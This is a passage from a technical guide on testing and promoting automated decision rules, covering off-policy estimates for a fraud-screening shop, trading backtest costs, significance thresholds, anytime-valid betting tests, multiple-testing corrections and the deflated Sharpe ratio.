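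Over ten weeks, 4,000 orders arrived that only the incumbent would block. A block counts as $0, a released genuine sale as $30 and a released fraud as −$300. The candidate would allow all 4,000 orders, so the estimate leaves out the 3,800 that were blocked and divides each of the 200 released results by 0.05, the chance of release. With 190 genuine sales and 10 frauds, the total is 20 × (190 × $30 − 10 × $300) = $54,000, which is $13.50 per order, or $5,400 a week, as before.

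The estimate is right on average only if the live system had some chance of taking every action that the candidate would take, a condition known as common support. The formula produces a number even when this condition fails. If the shop had released nothing, for example, the sum would have no terms and the estimate would be $0, whatever the true value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that two conditions are needed to replace a range of possible values with a single estimate. Every case must have had a chance of being observed, and among cases with the same recorded facts, whether the outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been. A random draw guarantees both conditions for the 400.

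The live system let through all 600 orders that only the candidate would block, so strictly speaking these fail the condition too. The shop instead calculates what blocking each order would have cost from what happened when it went through. This calculation is valid only if a wrongly blocked sale costs $30.

Rare actions make the estimate unstable. At a release rate of 5 per cent, one extra fraud changes the weekly estimate by $660. Had the shop released only 0.5 per cent of these orders, it would have had 20 outcomes after ten weeks, each representing 200 orders, and one extra fraud would have changed the estimate by $6,600. If one of those 20 orders were fraudulent, the estimated share of fraud would still be 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval would run from about 1 to 24 per cent. If the true share is 5 per cent, more than a third of trials this size would contain no fraud.

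*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that, in small samples, a log with none of the candidate's actions can give a smaller average squared error than a log with very few of them. With none, the estimate is always zero, so it has no variance, but it also provides no information about the candidate. A shop that can make only a handful of releases may do better to postpone the trial than to rely on its result.

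Unequal probabilities have a similar effect. Suppose the shop fears large orders and releases 2 per cent of the largest 1,000 and 6 per cent of the other 3,000. It still releases 200, but each of the 20 large ones represents 50 orders, while each of the other 180 represents about 17. The effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is 160, so the 200 outcomes are about as informative as 160 with equal weights.

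Analysts can limit the swings by capping the weights, which introduces some bias. They can also use a doubly robust estimator, which starts with a model's prediction for every case and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the prediction's errors. Neither method adds information about orders that nobody released.

### People who would have reacted

A customer whose genuine order the candidate blocks might pay with another card, in which case the shop loses nothing. She might also never return, and the shop would lose years of purchases. The shop has assumed that a wrongful block costs $30 on average. With 90 frauds and 510 genuine sales among the 600 extra blocked orders, the gain disappears if the average is really about $53.

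Shadow mode can't settle this, because the candidate hasn't blocked anyone. The shop would have to let it decide orders for a random 5 per cent of customers and compare what they spend over the next few months with what the others spend. The candidate would then stop about 30 of the 600 orders each week, 25 or 26 of them genuine. This is an A/B test because the customers are chosen at random. A "canary release" also gives a new version a small share of traffic, but its purpose is to see whether anything breaks, and engineers may choose one region or a quiet hour for it. That is sensible for finding crashes but weak for comparing costs, because those customers may differ from the rest.

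The lack of reactions in shadow records matters even more when the action is an offer. A rule that offers rent assistance helps a household only if the household accepts and the money prevents an eviction, and neither can happen while the rule is in shadow mode.

A small trial measures how individuals respond to being blocked or helped, but people also adapt to a rule once it applies to everyone. Valdrighi and colleagues model this with loan applicants who change what they report in order to pass. The shop's fraudsters could beat the candidate rule by waiting until their accounts are two days old. They have little reason to wait while the candidate decides only 5 per cent of orders, so it is likely to perform better in the trial than after promotion.

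### Orders that would have moved the price

A tester prices a paper purchase at the market price, but a large real purchase would have driven that price up.

*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) simulates this effect. A buyer pays the closing price plus half the gap between the buying and selling quotes, allowances for volatility and other slippage, and an impact term. By default, the impact term is 0.15 times the order's fraction of the period's trading volume. Suppose a million shares change hands at $100. An order for 350 shares moves the price by about half a cent. An order for 50,000 moves it by 75 cents, which adds $37,500 to the cost of a purchase that a simple paper-trading log records at $5 million. The 0.15 is a stress-test setting and doesn't describe any particular market.

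Xue ran twelve trading policies, five of them using signals from language models, on the same simulated prices. He ranked them by return relative to risk, first with every order filled at once and then with delays, partial fills and the orders' effect on prices. Agreement between the two rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.82 in a calm market and 0.21 in a volatile market with only two assets, though the intervals around these figures are wide and overlap. The policies' effect on prices was negligible at the account size of $100,000, so it can't explain the difference. When Xue repeated the test with $30 million for the policies that don't use language models, the simulator reduced between 33 and 95 per cent of fills because it limits each order's share of trading volume.

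Published tests of trading systems based on language models are often vague about these costs. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) reviews several and finds that they report different kinds of cost. One deducts 0.05 per cent per trade, and another reports the expense of running the system. A tester who charges a commission still has to specify the spread, the impact, the delay and the orders that fail.

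In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 AI methods for trading cryptocurrency, moved the best to an exchange's paper-trading service, and then gave the best of those real money for four weeks, with all settings frozen. GATs had the highest return in the 2025 backtest, a gain of 71.7 per cent, but paper trading between June and September 2026 exposed a loss of 8.8 per cent without risking any money. A backtest for the later period also showed a loss, of 15.9 per cent, so the main cause was a change in the market and not the way the exchange handled orders.

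Trading with a small sum exposes a rule to real delays, fees and failed orders. It shows almost nothing about how much large orders would move the price, because small orders barely move it. A rule that makes money with $10,000 may lose money with $10 million. The only direct check is to increase the sum in steps and compare the prices paid with the prices the paper log assumed.

### A marketplace rule that looked ready to launch

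A rule can do well in every test on stored data and still depend on a reaction that no stored data contain. In *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) compared 18 rules for raising the floor, the lowest price a seller will accept, in auctions for online advertising space. They used records of 53.3 million chances to bid over seven days to calculate what the seller would have earned under each rule if advertisers had not changed their bids.

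The best rule raises a low floor to a higher standard level whenever the bid is at least 100 price units above the old floor. It increased the seller's earnings per bidding opportunity by 47.7 per cent. The same rule, unchanged, increased them by 43.9 per cent on a later set of records covering nine days.

Shekhar and Howard then asked what a company would have done if it had relied on less evidence than they had. They tried five simpler decision procedures:

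- the replay of past auctions alone;
- the replay with limits on lost sales, clicks and purchases;
- the average off-policy estimate;
- a cautious lower estimate from the same method;
- the replay of the later records alone.

All five chose the same pricing rule as the full procedure but would have launched it at once, whereas the full procedure recommended testing it live first. The public records didn't contain the probabilities that off-policy evaluation needs, so Shekhar and Howard had simulated them. Nobody knew how advertisers would respond, either.

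The rule gives advertisers a strong reason to respond. It uses the bid to set the floor, so an advertiser can escape the higher floor by bidding less. Shekhar and Howard calculate that the gain would disappear if all reactions combined reduced the seller's earnings under the new rule by 32.3 per cent. Nobody has measured whether the reduction would be larger or smaller.

The comparison is less dramatic than it sounds, because the researchers defined the simpler procedures as launching whatever scored best and designed the full one so that it can't recommend a launch without live evidence. They ran no live test, so the rule might have succeeded if a company had launched it immediately. The agreement between the five procedures isn't strong confirmation, because all five used records of bids made under the old floors and would all be wrong together if the bids changed.

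A simple random split of the auctions wouldn't isolate each rule's effect either, because advertisers spend from one budget across many auctions. Money they save under one rule can raise their bids under the other. Shekhar and Howard recommend one to two weeks of shadow logging, followed by two to four weeks of a switchback test. The switchback test alternates the rules in one-hour blocks on each ad exchange, so that most of the competing bids in a block face the same rule. Budgets can still carry over between hours, and four weeks may be too short for advertisers to change their strategies.

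### When even a small trial is unacceptable

The shop can justify releasing 20 suspicious orders a week because each one puts about $300 at risk and the shop bears most of the loss. A court can't release one in twenty of the defendants it would otherwise detain to find out how many commit crimes, because the victims would suffer the harm and money wouldn't undo it. Detaining random people whom a judge would have freed is even worse. Some trials are illegal at any size. For example, a bank may not send money to a recipient under sanctions as a test.

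Limiting a trial to 5 per cent of cases limits how many can go wrong, but not how badly each one does. If one wrong decision could kill someone or bankrupt the firm, the share has to be zero. A trial can be easier to defend when help is scarce. If a county can help only 100 households a month, a lottery among those with similar needs leaves the total amount of help unchanged.

Courts can randomise whether an official sees an AI recommendation, which is less harmful than randomising the decision itself. D'Amour discusses a study design by Ben-Michael and colleagues that does this while the official still decides every case. The design measures the value of the advice. It doesn't fully measure what would happen if the system decided alone, because some of the people the system would release remain in custody whether or not the official sees its recommendation. But combining the decisions made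 with and without the recommendation can give narrower limits on the system's performance than either set gives by itself.

Without a trial, a cautious organisation can assume the worst about the outcomes it hasn't seen. Valdrighi and colleagues build this into training by using a pessimistic estimate wherever a label is missing, and in their lending simulations the resulting models came close to those trained on complete data. This approach requires reliable limits on how bad the missing outcomes could be. Without them, the shop would have to assume that all 400 orders were fraudulent, and no rule that allowed them could pass.

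An organisation can also run a trial that leaves out the cases it considers too risky. If the shop refuses to release any order over $5,000, it learns nothing about how many of those orders are fraudulent, and it can't infer that from a low fraud rate among smaller ones. It should then promote the candidate only for orders up to $5,000 and keep blocking the larger ones that the incumbent blocks.

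## How much evidence one rule needs before promotion

After its ten-week trial, the shop estimates that the candidate rule would save $17,100 a week. Whether that justifies promotion depends on how far off the estimate could be and what a mistake would cost. The calculations here assume a single candidate, written down before the test began. The same result would be weaker evidence if the candidate had been chosen as the best of 200 rules.

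### Comparing both rules on the same orders

A paired comparison subtracts one rule's cost from the other's on each order, so only the 1,000 disputed orders matter. If 5 per cent of the orders that only the incumbent blocks are fraudulent, as the trial suggests, the disputed orders look like this in an average week:

| Order | Number a week | Candidate's saving on each |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud that only the candidate blocks | 90 | $300 |
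| Genuine sale that only the candidate blocks | 510 | −$30 |
| Genuine sale that only the incumbent blocks | 380 | $30 |
| Fraud that only the incumbent blocks | 20 | −$300 |

The savings total $17,100. If the shop knew every outcome, this total would still vary by chance from week to week, with a standard deviation of about $3,300.

The shop could instead run one rule for a week and the other for the next. If about 500 of the 98,400 orders that both rules allow are fraudulent, those frauds cost about $150,000 under either rule, but their weekly number has a standard deviation of about 22, or $6,700. With the other sources of chance, the difference in cost between the two weeks would have a standard deviation of about $10,000, three times that of the paired comparison. The shop would need about nine times as much data to match the paired comparison's precision, because chance variation shrinks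 with the square root of the amount of data.

These figures treat every order as a separate piece of evidence. If one gang places 30 orders in an evening, the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to 30, so the true variation is larger than calculated. A cautious shop would count linked accounts as one case, or each day as a single result.

### Counting money, with separate limits on harm

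Counting mistakes would favour the wrong rule, because a missed fraud costs ten times as much as a blocked sale. On the 1,000 disputed orders, the incumbent makes 470 mistakes (90 missed frauds and 380 blocked genuine sales), while the candidate makes 530 (20 missed frauds and 510 blocked genuine sales). The candidate's mistakes cost less in total.

A total in dollars can also hide harm. The candidate turns away 130 more honest customers a week than the incumbent, and many of them may be people sending presents. Companies that run many experiments address this with guardrail metrics. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes these as measures that can stop a launch if they get worse, such as app crashes or calls to customer service. The shop could, for example, reject any rule that blocks more than 200 extra honest customers a week,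 however much it saves.

Spotify's *Statistical Methods* points out that a 5 per cent false positive rate applies to one test of one measure, while most experiments use several. The risk of a false promotion grows if success on any one measure is enough. If a candidate rule must save money and also stay within every limit, extra limits can't make a false promotion more likely, but they give a good rule more ways to fail.

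### Better than the incumbent, or not much worse

A superiority test checks whether the candidate is better than the incumbent. To pass, the whole confidence interval for its saving must be above zero. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the candidate is not much worse, so the interval can extend below zero, but by less than a small permitted loss called the margin.

The non-inferiority test makes sense when the new rule has some advantage other than saving money. Suppose a new version of the incumbent is easier to explain to customers, and the shop would accept it even if it cost up to $1,000 a week more. If the interval for the weekly saving runs from −$600 to $2,000, the new version fails the superiority test but passes the non-inferiority test. If the interval runs from −$8,000 to $9,000, it fails both. That second result means only that the test was too small to tell, though someone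 might describe it as "no significant difference".

The shop has to set the margin before the test and measure it from a fixed reference rule. If each new rule may be $1,000 a week worse than the one before, ten promotions could cost $10,000 a week.

### What a threshold of 0.05 does not promise

When a rule's test result has a p-value below 0.05, the chance that the result is false depends partly on what share of the proposer's rules are any good. Many people mistakenly take that chance to be 5 per cent. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, found versions of this mistake in the documentation for testing software and in books on the subject.

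Take 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are real improvements and 900 are no better than the incumbent. With 80 per cent power, 80 of the good rules pass. At a threshold of 0.05, so do 45 of the worthless ones, which makes 36 per cent of the 125 promotions false. At 0.005 with the same power, only four or five worthless rules pass, and the share falls to about 5 per cent. In general, if π is the share of proposals that are worthless and α is the threshold, the share of false promotions is

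απ / [απ + power × (1 − π)].

| Real improvements among proposals | False promotions at 0.05 | False promotions at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 10% | 36% | 5% |
| 1% | 86% | 38% |

A success rate of 10 per cent is realistic for ideas that people propose. Kohavi and colleagues collected published estimates of 33 per cent at Microsoft, 15 per cent at Bing, 10 per cent at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8 per cent for Airbnb's search. At a 10 per cent success rate, they put the share of apparent improvements that are false at 22 per cent rather than 36. Their figure is lower because they assume a two-sided test, where only half of the 5 per cent false-positive rate applies to apparent improvements. A machine that writes hundreds of rules in an afternoon could easily have a lower success rate than a product team, in which case even a threshold of 0.005 might be too lenient.

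The shop can estimate the rate, π, from its own record. In a comment on a shared copy of the paper, Kohavi gives the formula π = (power − pass rate) / (power − α). If 12.5 per cent of past proposals passed at α = 0.05 with 80 per cent power, then π is 0.675/0.75, or 90 per cent.

Low power makes the problem worse. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new web page, against 3 of 82 for the old one. The p-value was 0.009, and the headline reported a 337 per cent increase. They calculate that a test this small had only a 3 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent improvement. At that power, 63 per cent of significant results would be false even if a third of all ideas worked. This calculation assumes that 10 per cent is a realistic improvement. The test could have detected a real quadrupling of responses, but the researchers had never seen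 an improvement anywhere near that size in tens of thousands of tests. When a small test does detect a real improvement, it also tends to exaggerate it, because the result reaches the threshold only if chance has inflated it.

### How many cases a stricter threshold costs

The number of cases depends on how large the average difference is compared with its standard deviation from case to case. Suppose the candidate is better by 0.05 standard deviations per case. The average of *n* differences has a standard error, or typical chance error, of 1/√*n* standard deviations. To pass a one-sided test at 0.05, the average has to be 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a good rule to pass 80 per cent of the time, its true average has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above that. So 0.05 must equal about 2.49/√*n*, which gives

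*n* = (2.49/0.05)² ≈ 2,500 cases.

At a threshold of 0.005, the 1.645 becomes 2.576 and the number of cases required rises to about 4,700. In the example where 10 per cent of proposed rules are real improvements, the shop would need just under twice as many cases to reduce the share of promotions that are false from 36 to 5 per cent. An effect half as large would require four times as many cases at either threshold.

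These are numbers of pairs. For two separate groups, Kohavi and colleagues use a standard formula for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, 16 times the variance divided by the square of the effect. This gives 6,400 cases in each group.

The rule saves the shop an average of 17 cents per order, with a standard deviation of about $10, so the effect is 0.017 standard deviations. If every outcome were known, about 23,000 orders would be enough at a significance threshold of 0.05 and 43,000 at 0.005, which is less than half a week's business. But each released order represents 20, and the extra variation raises the requirement to a little over one week of orders at 0.05 and about two weeks at 0.005, plus the wait for the outcomes. Ten weeks were more than enough, provided the frauds didn't come in a few large clusters.

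For a non-inferiority test between two equally good rules, the margin replaces the effect in the formula. If the weekly difference had a standard deviation of $3,300, the shop would need more than a year to rule out a loss of $1,000 a week, but less than three weeks to rule out a loss of $5,000.

### Why daily checks break an ordinary test

The calculation assumes that the shop chooses the number of cases in advance and tests once. In practice, someone checks the results every day and is tempted to promote the rule the first time the p-value drops below 0.05. Doing so gives a worthless rule many chances to pass.

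If a shop promotes a new rule for beating the incumbent in at least 15 of 20 weeks, and tests it once at the end, the false positive rate is 2.1 per cent. If the shop instead calculates the p-value every week and stops as soon as it is below 0.05, a rule exactly as good as the incumbent passes within 20 weeks 9.9 per cent of the time. Five wins in the first five weeks are enough, and so are seven in the first eight. With no limit on the number of weeks, the rule will eventually pass.

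Statisticians have known since at least the 1940s that it is a problem to keep checking results and stop collecting data once they look significant. One of them called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for a significant result. One researcher who later disowned a famous finding recalled thinking that checking results along the way would save money. Ramdas and colleagues conclude that disapproval has not stopped the practice, and that researchers need tests that remain valid when people check results before all the data are in.

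### A test that allows constant checking

An anytime-valid test works like a series of bets. The shop starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each result, stakes part of its wealth on the candidate doing better than the incumbent. In the form that *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) sets out,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × difference).

The difference is the candidate's advantage on the next case, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The fraction staked, λ, is between 0 and 1 here, and the shop must choose it before seeing the result.

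If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the expected difference is zero or less each time, so the shop's expected wealth never rises above the original dollar. Suppose the shop plans to stop when its wealth first reaches $20. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were more than one in 20, its expected wealth on stopping would be more than $20 × 1/20 = $1, which is impossible. Such a candidate therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching $20, however often the shop checks the results. For a general error rate α, the threshold is 1/α dollars. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces this result, Ville's inequality, to Ville's work on betting against random sequences.

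With λ = 0.5 and weekly results of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. Seven straight wins give 17.1 and eight give 25.6, so the candidate passes after eight. If it loses one of the first eight weeks, it needs ten wins, because nine bring the wealth to only 19.2. The nine wins in ten weeks that had a p-value of 1.1 per cent would fall just short, unless the first eight weeks were all wins.

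λ affects how long a good rule takes to pass. For a candidate that really wins four weeks in five, λ = 0.5 typically takes about 16 weeks and λ = 0.1 about 54. With λ = 1, the first loss reduces the wealth to zero permanently. A shop that doesn't know which λ to choose can divide its starting dollar among several values and add up the results. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) shows that such a mixture has the same protection, because it also starts at one.

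The shop could bet on each disputed order instead of on whole weeks. Each released fraud stands for 20 frauds, so it counts as a loss of $6,000. Dividing every result by $6,000 keeps it between −1 and 1, and a fraud that only the candidate blocks then counts as 0.05. With λ = 0.5, the wealth would slightly more than triple in a typical week. It would pass 20 in the third week and, in the fifth, 200, which is the threshold for an error rate of 0.005. The shop should enter the orders in the sequence they arrived, each after the same waiting period, because otherwise the outcomes that become known quickly would dominate the early results.

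Being free to check the results at any time therefore adds a few weeks to the test. Two recent studies of tests that rank language models also found a modest disadvantage to checking freely. In a simulation in *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), standard tests run once on 2,000 items found an average of 12.98 of 13 real differences, and an anytime-valid test checked 200 times found 12.79. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of neighbouring models on one leaderboard, and the anytime-valid test left five undecided, one more than the ordinary test.

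### Automatic promotion on prediction errors

Software can also run the test and carry out the promotion without anyone's approval. *Bandits via Additive Quantized Representations* (Tavory, Touitou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method from Meta for contextual bandits, which are programs that choose an action for each case, see only that action's reward, and learn from it. The program predicts rewards by sorting cases into categories, and a shadow model tries out a finer level of sorting.

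1. The active model chooses an action. The shadow learns from the same reward but has no influence on the choice.
2. For each case, the program squares both models' prediction errors and subtracts the shadow's from the active model's.
3. At scheduled times, each twice as late as the one before, it adds up these differences over the last 1,000 cases.
4. If the sum is above a fixed bar, the shadow takes control and a new shadow starts one level deeper.

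The probability of promoting a shadow that doesn't predict better is provably at most α over the program's whole planned life. The proof uses Freedman's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded differences can drift by chance, even when the cases aren't independent. The program divides α among all the tests it might run.

The formula sets a very high threshold for promotion. With five million cases and α at 0.05, the shadow's squared error must be lower by more than 0.2 per case. Since rewards are 0 or 1, a model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.25, so a modest improvement could hardly pass. Tavory and colleagues also tried an ordinary paired test, which doesn't have the same guarantee, and report that both methods led to similar promotions.

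The guarantee also concerns predictions, and better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Suppose an order has a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent, just above the shop's break-even point, so the shop should block it. If one model predicts 20 per cent, the shop correctly blocks the order. If a second predicts 8 per cent, the shop wrongly allows it, even though that prediction is closer to the truth. A model can also improve its predictions on thousands of obviously safe orders without changing any decisions.

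Promotion also changes the data. The test measures predictions for actions the active model chose, but the promoted model will choose others. Tavory and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their experiments measured regret, the reward lost compared with ideal choices. On one dataset, the regret rate was 42.2 per cent for a model fixed at the starting depth and 38.8 per cent with automatic promotion. On another, the program promoted a shadow model, and the rate was 43.7 per cent, against 43.6 for the fixed model. For a rule that controls money, the test should therefore measure the difference in the cost of decisions, as in the shop's comparison.

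### The case for a looser threshold

Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, reject the aim of limiting false promotions. They argue that a company should adopt any change whose expected value is above zero, given its test result and the record of similar tests. They prove that this is equivalent to using a p-value threshold calculated from that record instead of set by custom. If the effects of past ideas followed a bell curve with an average of zero, the threshold is 0.5, so the company adopts any change that tests better than the current version.

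For one group of tests at Netflix, the best threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In simulations with similar figures, a threshold of 0.05 lost up to nearly 80 per cent of the possible gains. The researchers accept that their approach promotes many useless changes, but point out that most of these have small effects. For the shop, rejecting this candidate would cost $17,100 a week, while promoting a rule exactly as good as the incumbent would only add the work of maintaining it.

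Sudijono and colleagues also calculated that a threshold of 0.05 would be right for that Netflix group if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. It would also be right if implementing each change took roughly a year's work by several engineers or data scientists.

Chou and colleagues later applied the same principle to 123 past Netflix tests, estimating how much the company's main long-term measure would have improved under three different rules for choosing what to launch. They picked winners with one part of the data and measured their benefit with the rest, because using the same data for both would have exaggerated the gains. The rule they recommended would have increased the total gain by an estimated 33 per cent. The p-values for this improvement were between 0.07 and 0.09, so it was not statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Netflix adopted the rule anyway,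 because the possible gain was large and switching had little downside.

That decision accepted weaker evidence for the sake of the expected return. But the study doesn't show that looser thresholds work better, because all three rules required a statistically significant result and differed mainly in the short-term measure they used to predict long-term success. Chou and colleagues suggest using the same method to compare strict and loose thresholds.

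Strict thresholds also do more harm when the existing model is failing. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) studied software that detects network intrusions as attacks change. When the existing model's performance had collapsed, deploying only the new models that passed a promotion test restored less of it than deploying every new model, sometimes much less. When the existing model was still working well, using the tests usually gave slightly better results than deploying every new model, though not on every dataset.

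The argument for looser thresholds is persuasive when a company has a long record of similar tests and can easily undo a bad change. A new rule-writing system has no such record, and Sudijono and colleagues recommend other methods for tests unlike the earlier ones. They also suggest that a company can adopt a change on weak evidence but build further ideas only on results that pass a stricter test. For machine-written rules, that would mean promoting a promising rule but not showing it to the proposer as an example of what works until it passes the stricter test.

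### Losses too rare to appear in the trial

A ten-week average will probably miss a loss that happens once a year. The shop's candidate rule allows large orders from accounts between two and seven days old, which the incumbent always blocks. A gang that noticed could open thousands of accounts, wait five days and place 3,000 fraudulent orders in one weekend. At $300 an order, the shop would lose $900,000, slightly more than the $889,200 the candidate saves in a year.

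If such an attack has a one in 52 chance of happening in any week, a ten-week trial has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the weekly chance is below one in 52, the shop would need 155 weeks without an attack, or about three years. Even then, those weeks would provide little evidence about a gang that attacks because the rule has changed.

The anytime-valid test has the same problem. Betting on individual orders shows only that the candidate was better in the weeks tested. To cover the attack, the shop would have to treat each week as one result and divide it by the worst possible loss, $900,000. A normal week's saving of $17,100 would then count as 0.019. Even if the shop staked everything each time and saved that much every week, its wealth would take 160 weeks to reach 20.

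A better approach is to limit the loss directly. Before promotion, the shop can replay old and invented attacks through the candidate and look at the worst result instead of the average. It can also set a cap, in code outside the rule, so that the candidate allows at most 100 orders a day that the incumbent would have blocked. The candidate allows about 57 such orders on an ordinary day, so the cap would rarely matter, but it would limit the loss from a two-day attack to $60,000.

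## Choosing the best of many proposed rules

The shop's candidate passed a test meant for a single rule written down in advance. If the proposer writes 200 rules and the shop keeps the one with the best results, that test is far too easy. A rule as good as the incumbent has a 1.1 per cent chance of winning at least nine weeks out of ten. Among 200 such rules, about two will do so on average, and if their results are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will. Someone who sees only the winning rule's results can't tell that it was lucky.

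This is selection bias, and it can happen without anyone cheating. Even if each of the 200 tests is correct, it is a mistake to treat the best result as if it were the only one.

The same thing happens with estimated dollar savings. After ten weeks, the shop's estimate of a rule's weekly saving has a standard error of about $2,300. A worthless rule tested alone has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to save more than about $3,800 a week. The best of 200 equally noisy worthless rules will, on average, appear to save a little over $6,000. An apparent saving of $5,000 is fairly good evidence for a rule tested alone, but the best of 200 worthless rules could easily show it by luck. The candidate's $17,100 is far enough above both figures that the shop could promote it even if it were the best of 200.

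### The best of 100 worthless trading strategies

Finance researchers have studied this problem closely, because anyone with a file of old prices can test thousands of strategies on it. They usually measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average excess return over a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A strategy with an average daily excess return of 0.04 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 per cent has a daily ratio of 0.04. Multiplying by the square root of the 252 trading days in a year gives an annual ratio of 0.63.

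An annual ratio measured over *y* years has a standard error of about 1/√*y*, so after one year the standard error is 1. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the best ratio to expect from *N* independent strategies after one year if all of them are worthless:

(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard errors on the bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. For 100 strategies, the sum is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68, or about 2.5. For ten it is 1.57, and for 1,000 about 3.3.

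More data lowers these figures, because over *y* years the expected best ratio is smaller by a factor of √*y*. With five years of prices, the best of 45 independent worthless strategies can be expected to show a ratio of 1. A language model can write 45 strategies in minutes, but new price data accumulates only as time passes.

Even without a search, a modest strategy takes a long time to confirm. If the true annual ratio is 0.5, it takes 16 years for the standard error, 1/√*y*, to fall to half that ratio. The measured ratio then has only a 50 per cent chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 32 years in total.

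Tests of trading systems based on language models are often much shorter. *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested, in separate periods of about a month, an agent that rewrites its own trading instructions. Over one month, the standard error of an annual ratio is about 3.5. In September 2025, the agent running on GPT-5-mini had a ratio of 8.43, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had 8.22. In April 2025, the agent's ratio was −2.53 and the fund's was −0.02. The same market moves affect both, so the comparison is less noisy than either figure alone, but the September gap of 0.21 is still no evidence of skill.

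### Raising the threshold for the number of tries

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false positive rate by the number of tests. For 200 rules and an overall rate of 5 per cent, each rule has to pass at a significance level of 0.00025, which would require an apparent saving of about $8,000 a week. The chance of promoting at least one worthless rule is then at most 5 per cent, however the rules are related. The correction is too strict when many of the rules are nearly the same. If 200 versions differ only by an hour or two in the age limit for accounts, testing them all is effectively only a few separate tests.

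A shop that expects to adopt many rules can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of worthless rules among those it promotes. In the usual procedure, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times the permitted share, divided by the number of tests. It then promotes that rule and every rule with a smaller p-value. With 200 rules and a permitted share of 10 per cent, the threshold for the tenth p-value is 0.005. If that p-value is the last to meet its threshold, the shop promotes ten rules and can expect at most about one to be worthless.

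Both corrections require a full count of the tests, which can be hard to get when many people search the same data. In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) examined the hundreds of factors proposed to explain why some shares earn more than others. They argue that a new factor should have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 3.0, instead of the customary 2, because so many others have already been tried. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would then need 36 years of data instead of 16. A language model trained on this research starts with ideas that survived other people's searches, so counting only its own tries understates the number of tests.

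### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for the number of tries and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Their method begins with a threshold, the ratio that the best of *N* worthless strategies would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))].

The part in brackets is the earlier formula, and *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the tries. The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner is above the threshold:

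DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *s* × SR + ((*k* − 1)/4) × SR²)].

SR is the winner's ratio per period, such as a day, and *T* is the number of periods. The skewness, *s*, is negative if a strategy usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot. The kurtosis, *k*, is 3 for a bell curve and higher if extreme returns are common. Negative skewness and high kurtosis make a given ratio less reliable, so they increase the denominator. Φ converts the result into a probability, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. A DSR of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true ratio was only SR₀ would produce a result this high 5 per cent of the time.

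*What survives honest evaluation* (Gencay, 2026) describes a language model's search for a trading strategy in five years of share prices. The best of 102 recorded tries had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, but the strategy failed. The threshold was 1.21, which implies that the tries' ratios had a standard deviation of just under 0.48. If the strategy's returns followed a bell curve, it was (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 = 1.07 standard errors above the threshold, which gives the DSR of 0.86 that Gencay reports.

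If someone had reported only ten of those tries, with the same spread, the threshold would have been 0.75 and the DSR 0.98, so the same strategy with the same returns would have passed. Anyone who uses the formula therefore needs a trial ledger, a record of every rule that the proposer tested, including those it dropped. In Gencay's system, all backtests run through one piece of software that writes the ledger entries automatically, so the count doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. The shop could do the same, recording each rule's text, the data it ran on and the estimated saving. The ledger should also include variants that an analyst tries by hand.

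A complete ledger can still overstate how many different ideas the proposer tried. The model's 99 valid strategies used only 22 combinations of features, but Gencay counted each strategy as a separate try, which made the test harder to pass. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent tries from how closely the strategies' results are correlated.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

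Another method tests whether choosing the strategy with the best past results helps at all. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) defines the probability in its title as the chance that the strategy with the best results in one part of the data ranks below the median in the rest.

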